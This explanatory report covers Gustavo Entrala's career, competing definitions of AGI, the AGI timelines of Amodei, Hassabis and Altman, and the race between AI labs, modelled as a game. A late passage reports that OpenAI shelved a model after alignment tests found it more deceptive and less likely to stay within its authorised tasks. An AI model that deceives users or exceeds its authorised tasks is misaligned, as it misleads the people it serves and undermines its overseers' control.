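# Gustavo Entrala on artificial general intelligence, its timelines and the race between AI labs

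## Who Gustavo Entrala is and how he explains AGI

Gustavo Entrala is a Spanish communications consultant, Forbes columnist and YouTube presenter. He trained as a journalist, co-founded the agency 101 and helped bring the Vatican onto Twitter under Pope Benedict XVI. He now also runs workshops on digital culture and emerging technologies. One such technology is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are all trying to build it.

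None of the sources consulted contains Entrala's own views on AGI. Searches up to December 2026 paired his name with AGI and with the heads of the three companies, and covered YouTube, Forbes España, the publications of the consultancy LLYC and podcasts. These searches turned up no video, column or interview in which he discusses AGI or any other kind of AI. His YouTube channel is the most likely place for such material, and he may well have explained AGI at length there, but it would not open and the search ended before every alternative had been tried. The account of his career below therefore relies on profiles and press interviews, and the definitions of AGI are other people's.

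### Career

Entrala comes from Granada and settled in Madrid. His early digital work was for newspapers, including the business daily Expansión and the sports daily Marca, according to *Caro Gustavo Entrala*, a profile that Escuelas Católicas, Spain's association of Catholic schools, published in September 2017 ahead of a talk by him. He and a partner, Carlos García-Hoz, then founded 101, an agency that focused on the internet, particularly fan websites for pop singers such as Madonna, Alejandro Sanz and Miguel Bosé.

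The Vatican job began when Entrala wrote, unprompted, to offer his agency's services. He was 43 and, by his own account, not a good Catholic when he told the story to Bergamo (2013) for her column in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S. Paulo. He had read a letter in which Benedict XVI wrote that the Church could have avoided some of its crises by communicating more over the internet. In the version that Escuelas Católicas published, the agency, 101, sent its offer by post because nobody there could find an official email address. Four months later Federico Lombardi, the Vatican's spokesman, called Entrala's mobile phone and asked him to come and teach. Entrala recalled nearly falling off his chair. The three-day workshop was for 25 staff from the Vatican's communication departments.

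A second commission followed, for News.va, a portal that gathered the Holy See's news. Benedict announced it in a tweet on 28 June 2011. In Almudí's *Benedicto XVI se zambulló en las redes sociales*, Entrala recalls that the pope asked him why the Church should be on social media. Entrala replied, "For the young people," and the pope was happy with that.

Entrala said that he and his colleagues spent 2011 and 2012 persuading the Vatican to open a personal account for the pope. They chose the name @Pontifex, from a papal title whose Latin roots mean "bridge-builder", and the account opened on 12 December 2012, according to 9Colonne's *Leo XIV inherits social media accounts of his predecessors*. It had about ten million followers by October 2013. Under Leo XIV, the present pope, the accounts in nine languages have a total of 52 million followers. Nearly all of the story behind the account comes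 from Entrala or from people introducing him to an audience, so it is better evidence of what he did than of how much the outcome depended on him.

By 2017 he was giving a talk on the episode, "De Summus Pontifex a @pontifex". He also wrote a blog on communication and trends, Inspirinas, and made a music podcast, Cassetify, with his niece.

Entrala advises banking, technology and consumer goods companies on future strategy and has consulted for the Spanish government and the Vatican, according to *Gustavo Entrala*, a profile on the website of LLYC, a marketing and corporate affairs consultancy. He also sits on LLYC's European Advisory Board, whose members, around 20 in total, offer "strategic and reputational guidance and access to opportunities" (LLYC, 2025). His YouTube channel has over 350,000 subscribers according to the profile, but the profile is undated, so the current figure could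 be quite different.

### What people mean by AGI

Whether AGI has arrived depends a good deal on who defines it. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Movia (2023), in *A hombros de ¿delirantes?*, quotes a similar definition in Spanish: AI that surpasses human ability at most tasks with economic value. This definition doesn't require autonomy and refers to "tasks" rather than "work", and both differences make it easier to meet. A tool that performs most tasks better than a person, but needs a person to decide what to do next and check the result, would meet the Spanish definition but not the charter's.

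Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do whatever a person working remotely can do through a computer. It can carry out by itself tasks that would take that person days or weeks. It needs no body, though it can direct robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and its owner can run millions of copies at once. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

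Journalists shorten such definitions in ways that do not agree. Fortune (2025) described AGI as "human-or-better intelligence", which a machine could achieve by matching people. Robin Pomeroy, who hosts the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos, introduced a conversation between Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind by describing AGI as "smarter than humans at just about everything". This is a much higher standard, close to what most writers call superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field.

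The Spanish government has used the term in yet another sense. *HispanIA 2040* (2025) is a study of how AI could improve the country's future, by the government's foresight office, the Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia. Its foreword describes AGI as what Hollywood projects and Silicon Valley promises, and says it "todavía no existe" (does not yet exist). The foreword opens by predicting that AI will not become a person, at least not in the coming decades. Neither OpenAI's test nor Amodei's requires personhood, so a laboratory could meet either one without contradicting the government's prediction.

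There is also the matter of what separates AGI from the AI people already use. Kinas (2026), in *Insights from the Frontier*, drew a list of missing abilities from eight interviews recorded that January, at Davos and related events, with Hassabis, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and others. It has four entries:

- continual learning, the ability to go on learning after training has finished;
- planning over a long horizon;
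- world models, or internal representations of how the world behaves;
- robustness, which is roughly the ability to keep working when conditions change.

The definitions would classify a hypothetical system differently even if it had only the first of these gaps. Suppose a model outperforms leading specialists in biology, mathematics and programming. It works alone at a computer for weeks at a time, and its owner can run millions of copies. It has no robot body, and it keeps no memory of a job after finishing it.

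The system counts as powerful AI by Amodei's list, which includes neither a body nor a memory that builds up from one job to the next. It is less clear whether it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter. Nursing, cooking and building are economically valuable work that a model confined to a computer can't do, so if they count, the system probably falls short of "most". If "work" means only desk work, it has a strong case, although even a brilliant employee who had to start afresh every Monday would do poorly in many offices. The everyday definition is matching people across most intellectual tasks. Anyone who judges task by task would say the system meets it, but anyone who considers learning a trade over several years an intellectual task would disagree. The system doesn't meet the Spanish government's definition, because nothing in the description makes it a someone.

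So a statement that AGI has arrived, or is five years off, means little unless the speaker says which test applies. The heads of the AI labs do not always say. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Altman telling a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and Hassabis speaking of "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The singularity is a supposed point beyond which AI-driven technological change becomes too fast for people to foresee. Neither remark is a claim that any system has passed the charter's test or satisfied Amodei's list.

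## When AGI will arrive, according to the lab leaders and to Entrala

At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI could be better than people at everything by about 2027 or 2028. In the same conversation, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade. Either of them may have changed his mind since. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said, without giving a year, that AGI will arrive.

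Entrala's own expectations are unknown, and no passage has been found in which he presents any of these three forecasts. He has covered AI at least once, in an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, but the one available account of the interview reports only what Hinton said.

### Amodei: one to two years, maybe longer

At Davos in January 2026, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, reminded Amodei of a forecast he had made in Paris a year earlier. In her paraphrase, a model would be able to do everything a person can, at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields, by 2026 or 2027. Amodei answered that exact timing is always hard to predict but that he did not expect the forecast to be "that far off", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Later he said that AI "better than humans at everything" might arrive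 in one to two years, which would be between January 2027 and January 2028, or "maybe a little longer than that".

*AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), a blog post on whether AGI needs better algorithms, quotes an undated remark in which he said that eyeballing the rate of improvement "does make you think that we'll get there by 2026 or 2027". His Davos forecast moves this slightly later, dropping 2026 and adding early 2028.

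Amodei's target has also changed. His 2024 essay defines powerful AI as better than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so people could still be ahead in some, which the word "everything" rules out. He used that word in passing while answering a question about jobs, so he probably did not mean to set a harder test. But anyone who holds him to it will be judging a different forecast from the one in the essay.

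His reasoning runs through software. Models become good at coding and at AI research, and the lab uses them to build the next generation of models. Those are better again at coding and research, so each round takes less time. He and Hassabis call this "closing the loop". (The podcast's co-host, Benjamin Larsen, explained the phrase more loosely, as any system that acts, observes the result and adapts.)

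As evidence for the early steps, Amodei said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write code and only edit what the model produces. He thought that models might be six to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job from start to finish, which would mean by January 2027 at the latest. He said that AI cannot speed up some parts of the loop, naming chips, their manufacture and the time it takes to train a model. He could therefore easily imagine the whole process taking a few years, but he found it "very hard" to see it taking longer and guessed that it would go faster than people imagine. He gave no probabilities for these estimates.

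Amodei also stood by his forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. Minton Beddoes objected that economists had found no discernible effect on employment. Amodei agreed that there had been none when he first made the forecast, but thought he could now see the effect beginning in software. Asked why the jobs would last up to five years if machines may be better at everything in two, he replied that the effects would lag behind the technology because replacing people takes time and workers move into new occupations, as they did when machines took over farming, which had once employed 80% of people. He worries that AI will eventually advance faster than workers can adapt.

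### Hassabis: even odds by the end of the decade

Minton Beddoes put Hassabis's forecast to him as a 50% chance, by the end of the decade, of a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, and he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Later in the conversation he described his timeline as five to ten years, which from January 2026 means 2031 to 2036. The two statements don't quite fit, since an even chance by the end of 2030 puts half of the probability before that range begins. The 50% figure is the better guide because Minton Beddoes asked him about it directly and he confirmed it.

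If we assume, crudely, that the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, Hassabis's even odds over the five years to the end of 2030 work out at about 13% a year. That gives about a 24% chance by January 2028, the end of Amodei's one-to-two-year range. The chance by then would be lower if Hassabis expects most of the progress late in the decade.

Amodei and Hassabis are forecasting different things, so their dates are not directly comparable. Hassabis includes "physical AI, robotics working" in AGI, whereas Amodei's "powerful AI" needs no body. A lab could reach Amodei's goal years before it reached Hassabis's, so both forecasts could come true.

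Hassabis thinks the path to automation is clearest in coding and mathematics, where answers can be verified. In chemistry or physics, somebody may have to run an experiment to check a prediction, which takes longer. He also thinks current systems lack something. He considers coming up with a question, theory or hypothesis "much much harder" than solving an existing conjecture, and regards it as the highest level of scientific creativity. He said there may be "one or two missing ingredients". *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes a similar remark from him, that AGI might need "one or two big innovations".

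Amodei attributed their disagreement to how fast the labs close the loop on coding. Hassabis could see the loop working in coding and mathematics but was unsure whether it could close fully without a person in it. In some domains, he said, "you may need AGI itself" to close it. If that is true of the domains that matter, the case for an early date is much weaker, because it relies on the loop to produce AGI. Robotics could slow progress further by adding hardware to the loop.

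Hassabis was less worried about jobs than Amodei. He expected AI to start affecting internships and junior jobs in 2026, but thought that new jobs and cheap, powerful tools could more than make up for this over the next five years or so. After AGI, he said, "we would be in uncharted territory". Both men would prefer AGI to arrive on Hassabis's later timeline. Hassabis thought a somewhat slower pace might help society get the transition right. Amodei told him "I prefer your timelines" and acknowledged that Hassabis might be right.

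### Altman: no date

Altman is the least specific of the three. *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes him as saying that "everything based off what we see today is that it will happen". The quotation is undated and gives neither a year for AGI nor a definition of it, so it is hard to see what could prove it wrong.

His July 2026 comment about being in the singularity sounds more definite. If he meant the word as Larsen does, AI that improves itself faster than humans can understand or control, he was saying that the self-improvement loop had closed, which neither Amodei nor Hassabis had claimed in January. But he may only have meant that AI is now changing very fast, which few people would dispute. He gave no date in either remark, so it is impossible to tell whether his forecast has changed.

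### Entrala's interview with Hinton

Entrala interviewed Hinton in December 2025 at the earliest. Guarnizo (2026), in *La inteligencia que inquieta*, discusses the interview alongside Jon Hernández's conversation with Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, on 8 May 2026. By Guarnizo's account, Hinton told Entrala that AI could overtake people in many cognitive domains, and that there is no guarantee people can fully control it once it does. His advice was "aprenda a pensar" (learn to think).

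Guarnizo reports no date for AGI from Hinton or Entrala, and none of Entrala's questions or comments. The essay is a weak record even of what Hinton said. Guarnizo acknowledges writing it with the help of AI, quotes only that one phrase from the interview, and mixes Hinton's statements with reflections on Prometheus, the Golem and Frankenstein. Entrala's choice of guest suggests that he takes the subject seriously, but it doesn't show that he shares Hinton's worries, since interviewers often invite people they disagree with.

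So there is no Spanish version by Entrala to compare with what Amodei, Hassabis or Altman said. Such a comparison would need to check whether the Spanish kept the original's qualifications. For Amodei's Davos forecast, a headline such as "La AGI llegará en 2027" (AGI will arrive in 2027) would replace powerful AI with AGI, turn a "maybe" into a certainty and omit the condition the forecast depends on, that AI soon speeds up AI research. A fair rendering need not be much longer: "Amodei cree que en uno o dos años, quizá algo más, podría haber una IA mejor que las personas en todo, si la propia IA acelera la investigación." This keeps the range, the doubt and the condition.

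Even the longer sentence omits Amodei's commercial interest. Minton Beddoes remarked on stage that Anthropic was raising money at an extraordinary valuation, and investors have more reason to pay that price if powerful AI is two years away than if it is ten. The forecast may still be sincere, but an audience would want to know about this interest when deciding how far to trust it.

### The sceptics

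The Spanish government's *HispanIA 2040* is compatible with the lab leaders' predictions, although it appears to contradict them. The Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia published it in March 2025. Its prologue says that AGI does not yet exist and that the public imagines it sometimes with hope and often with fear. Ten months later, Amodei and Hassabis were still placing AGI in the future.

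Other doubts concern how labs have improved their models, which is largely by making them bigger and training them with more data and computing power. *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as doubting that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Another researcher it quotes is "pretty sure" that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, isn't the last one. If they are right, AGI depends on a discovery, and nobody can predict when that will happen by extending a trend. This counts against Amodei's eyeballing more than against Hassabis's forecast, which already allows for an innovation or two.

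Larsen doubts that AGI will arrive on a particular day. He leads a World Economic Forum council on AGI, whose working definition of AGI is a system that can perform tasks requiring human-like cognition in a range of digital settings. He thinks some systems already do this to some extent. He calls today's AI "jagged" because it can answer a superhuman range of questions but may forget what a user said five minutes earlier. If AGI arrives gradually, careful observers could agree on all the facts and still date its arrival years apart.

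## How Entrala describes the race between OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others

The searches described earlier missed one video in which Entrala discusses AGI. Video Highlight's *La fascinante historia del Juego de Tronos de la IA* (The fascinating story of AI's Game of Thrones) reproduces the description he wrote for the video, along with a machine-made summary. In the description he presents the race to AGI as a feud among a few rich and touchy people. He places OpenAI in the lead and doesn't say whether the rivalry makes AI better or more dangerous.

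The video probably dates from spring 2024, because Entrala treats Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in late February that year, as recent news, so his ranking of the companies is probably more than two years old. Only the description is reliable evidence of his opinions. The summary shows roughly which events he covers, but its details are unreliable. For example, it says that a biology olympiad medallist called "Chelsea Boss" answered 60 questions for Bill Gates, but OpenAI's GPT-4 answered them.

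### Egos, money and a birthday party

Entrala describes a war among inventors, scientists, entrepreneurs and big technology companies to reach AGI first, and tells viewers to get the popcorn. He writes that "un montón de dinero" (a heap of money) is at stake, along with the transformation of people's jobs, which will change societies in ways nobody can predict. He does not define AGI or give a date for it.

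OpenAI is the company that "ahora mismo es referente del sector" (right now sets the standard for the sector), and Anthropic is one of its big competitors. Google, Microsoft and Facebook are also competing. Entrala thought Google was in enough trouble that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, might soon lose his job.

Entrala casts Altman as Littlefinger, the schemer in *Game of Thrones* who profits by setting other people against each other. He writes that Altman has a part in every plot and that his behaviour, which some people call manipulative, has divided the industry. In Entrala's account, Anthropic came out of one crisis of trust at OpenAI, a later crisis could have destroyed OpenAI, and by the time of the video OpenAI's main partner did not trust Altman either. Musk is the other main character. His friendship with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, ended at a birthday party for Musk,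 and OpenAI grew out of the quarrel. An 11-minute chapter is named after the party, "El cumpleaños rojo" (the red birthday), in reference to the massacre at a wedding in the series.

Entrala says that the people in this race have infinite egos, pockets full of dollars and very thin skins, and that their disagreements have dramatic consequences. Another chapter covers the war for talent, which he says began in 2012 at the home of the investor Peter Thiel. Chips come up only in the summary, which credits Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, with turning graphics cards made for gaming into the hardware that trains AI.

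The description does not mention Spain, Latin America, any European company or rivalry with China. It also leaves out Amodei and Hassabis, though Hassabis has a large part in the summary. The summary lists the Chinese company Baidu among the firms that took an interest in DeepMind before Google bought it, and it mentions the French company Mistral because Microsoft invested in it.

Entrala reports that the contenders argue about the dangers. Some fear that machines will end up running the world. Others fear that the "tiránico monopolio" (tyrannical monopoly) of a single company will replace capitalism. He does not say which fear he shares. Slowing everyone down might help with the first, but the second is a reason to want several strong competitors.

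The summary describes one episode in which competition seems to have made a company less careful, and another in which a lab could use rivalry between buyers to obtain promises about safety, at least on paper. In February 2023 Google learned that Microsoft was about to launch a search engine with a chatbot in it, and hurried to present its own chatbot, Bard, first. Bard made errors in the demonstration and Google's reputation suffered. In the earlier sale of DeepMind, the founders would sell only to a buyer that accepted independent oversight and ruled out military use. Facebook offered more money but refused the conditions, so Google bought the company for $650 million.

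### Why a lab speeds up when it would rather not

A race, in the strict sense, is a competition in which each lab moves faster because it expects its rivals to, which can happen even if no one is vain or greedy. Suppose two labs, A and B, are level. Both think AGI built in a hurry could go badly wrong, and both would use extra time for testing. But if A slows down and B does not, A loses customers and staff to B and still has to live with whatever B builds. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for A, with 4 the best. The same numbers apply to B with the roles reversed.

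| | B slows down | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4 | 1 |
| A speeds up | 3 | 2 |

A does better by matching what it expects B to do, whether that is slowing down (4 against 3) or speeding up (2 against 1). B reasons in the same way, so both can end up speeding up and getting 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by slowing down.

A's choice depends on the probability, p, that it thinks B will slow down. On average, slowing down is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p to A, and speeding up is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Slowing down is better only if p is more than one half. So two labs that both want to go slowly will race if neither thinks the other is more likely than not to slow down.

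That version is hopeful because trust alone would solve the problem. But if A thinks reaching AGI alone would be worth 5, more than the 4 it gets when both go slowly, speeding up is better for A whatever B does. If B thinks the same, they are in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Both still prefer 4 each to 2 each, but neither can rely on the other's promise to slow down unless somebody can enforce it.

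Entrala tells the story through the leaders' personalities, and neither the description nor the summary contains this argument. His story does fit it in two places. The distrust he describes between Altman, Musk and Page would lower p. He also says the contenders are competing to be the ones who best defend the rest of us from a dystopian future. A leader who believes he is the best defender, or who has the ego Entrala describes, would put a high value on winning alone, which turns the hopeful version into the prisoner's dilemma.

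The founding of OpenAI is an example of how an attempt to make AI safer added a competitor to the race. According to the summary, Musk came to see Google as a risk to humanity. To counter Page, he backed a new lab with Altman, which gave DeepMind a formidable opponent.

If personalities are the main cause of the race, calmer leaders would make a large difference, but if incentives are the main cause, a new chief executive at OpenAI would face much the same choice as Altman. Entrala's account explains well why particular companies exist and why they fell out. It explains less well why companies run by people with very different temperaments have all kept going at full speed.

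### The race in late 2026

OpenAI no longer sets the standard alone. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The change was already visible in September, when Science Media Centre España's *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"* noted that the model had very mixed results on some benchmarks and that Anthropic's Claude 5.1 still led on certain measures of software development. Google has recovered from the weakness that made Entrala wonder about Pichai's job. The three companies are now close together, and the single-company monopoly has not arrived.

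The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the leaders. This complicates the example of two labs, because Chinese labs might catch up if the three American companies agreed to stop for half a year. Each of the three would have to guess what companies outside the agreement would do, as well as whether the other two would keep to it.

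The sums have also grown. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, according to Video Highlight. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Such commitments discourage labs from slowing down for reasons that have little to do with ego, since a lab must still pay its computing bills while it waits.

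In September 2026 the heads of the main AI companies called for slower growth. President Trump answered that the only control AI needs is a "strong and intelligent" president like him, and spoke of a "sick conspiracy", according to Portillo (2026), reporting for the Spanish radio network Onda Cero. The station also asked whether the executives' warning reflected a real danger or was a manoeuvre to gain control. Its guest, Julio Gonzalo, a professor at UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, said there was a race to achieve superintelligence.

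The calls for a slowdown don't show whether the companies were sincere. People had reason to be suspicious, because the companies asking for a slowdown were the ones going fastest, and a slowdown that applied to everybody could protect their lead over newcomers. But the two-lab example predicts the same behaviour from sincere people. A lab that prefers 4 to 2 will call for everyone to slow down and will keep going until it believes that the others will stop. Better evidence would be whether the companies accept rules that work against their own interests, or slow down when nobody else does.

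### Can one lab slow down alone?

Anthropic tried to slow down in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (making sure a model does what its developers intend) and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Smaller-scale research continues.

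*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, gives a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. That is at most about 7% of the delay's six-week minimum. The estimate comes from a model and could be well off, but a small effect is plausible when rivals keep training and Anthropic continues its own smaller experiments. Anthropic may still benefit from six weeks of work on security, since a stolen model would help whoever took it.

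OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI later said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

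OpenAI gave something up by shelving a finished model, and it did so without waiting for Anthropic or Google to do the same. A sceptic could answer that OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. OpenAI was also not out of the market for long, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Withholding a model from the public may not slow the race at all, because a lab can still use what it learned from the model to build the next one.

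So a lab can slow down alone for a few weeks and stay among the leaders. Neither case shows whether it could do so for a year, which would be a far greater sacrifice. A short delay could still matter if it changed what rivals expect. In the hopeful version of the two-lab example, a visible sacrifice by A might persuade B that A is more likely than not to hold back, so B would want to slow down too. But six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company with $895 billion in commitments, so it would be weak evidence for a rival that was already suspicious.
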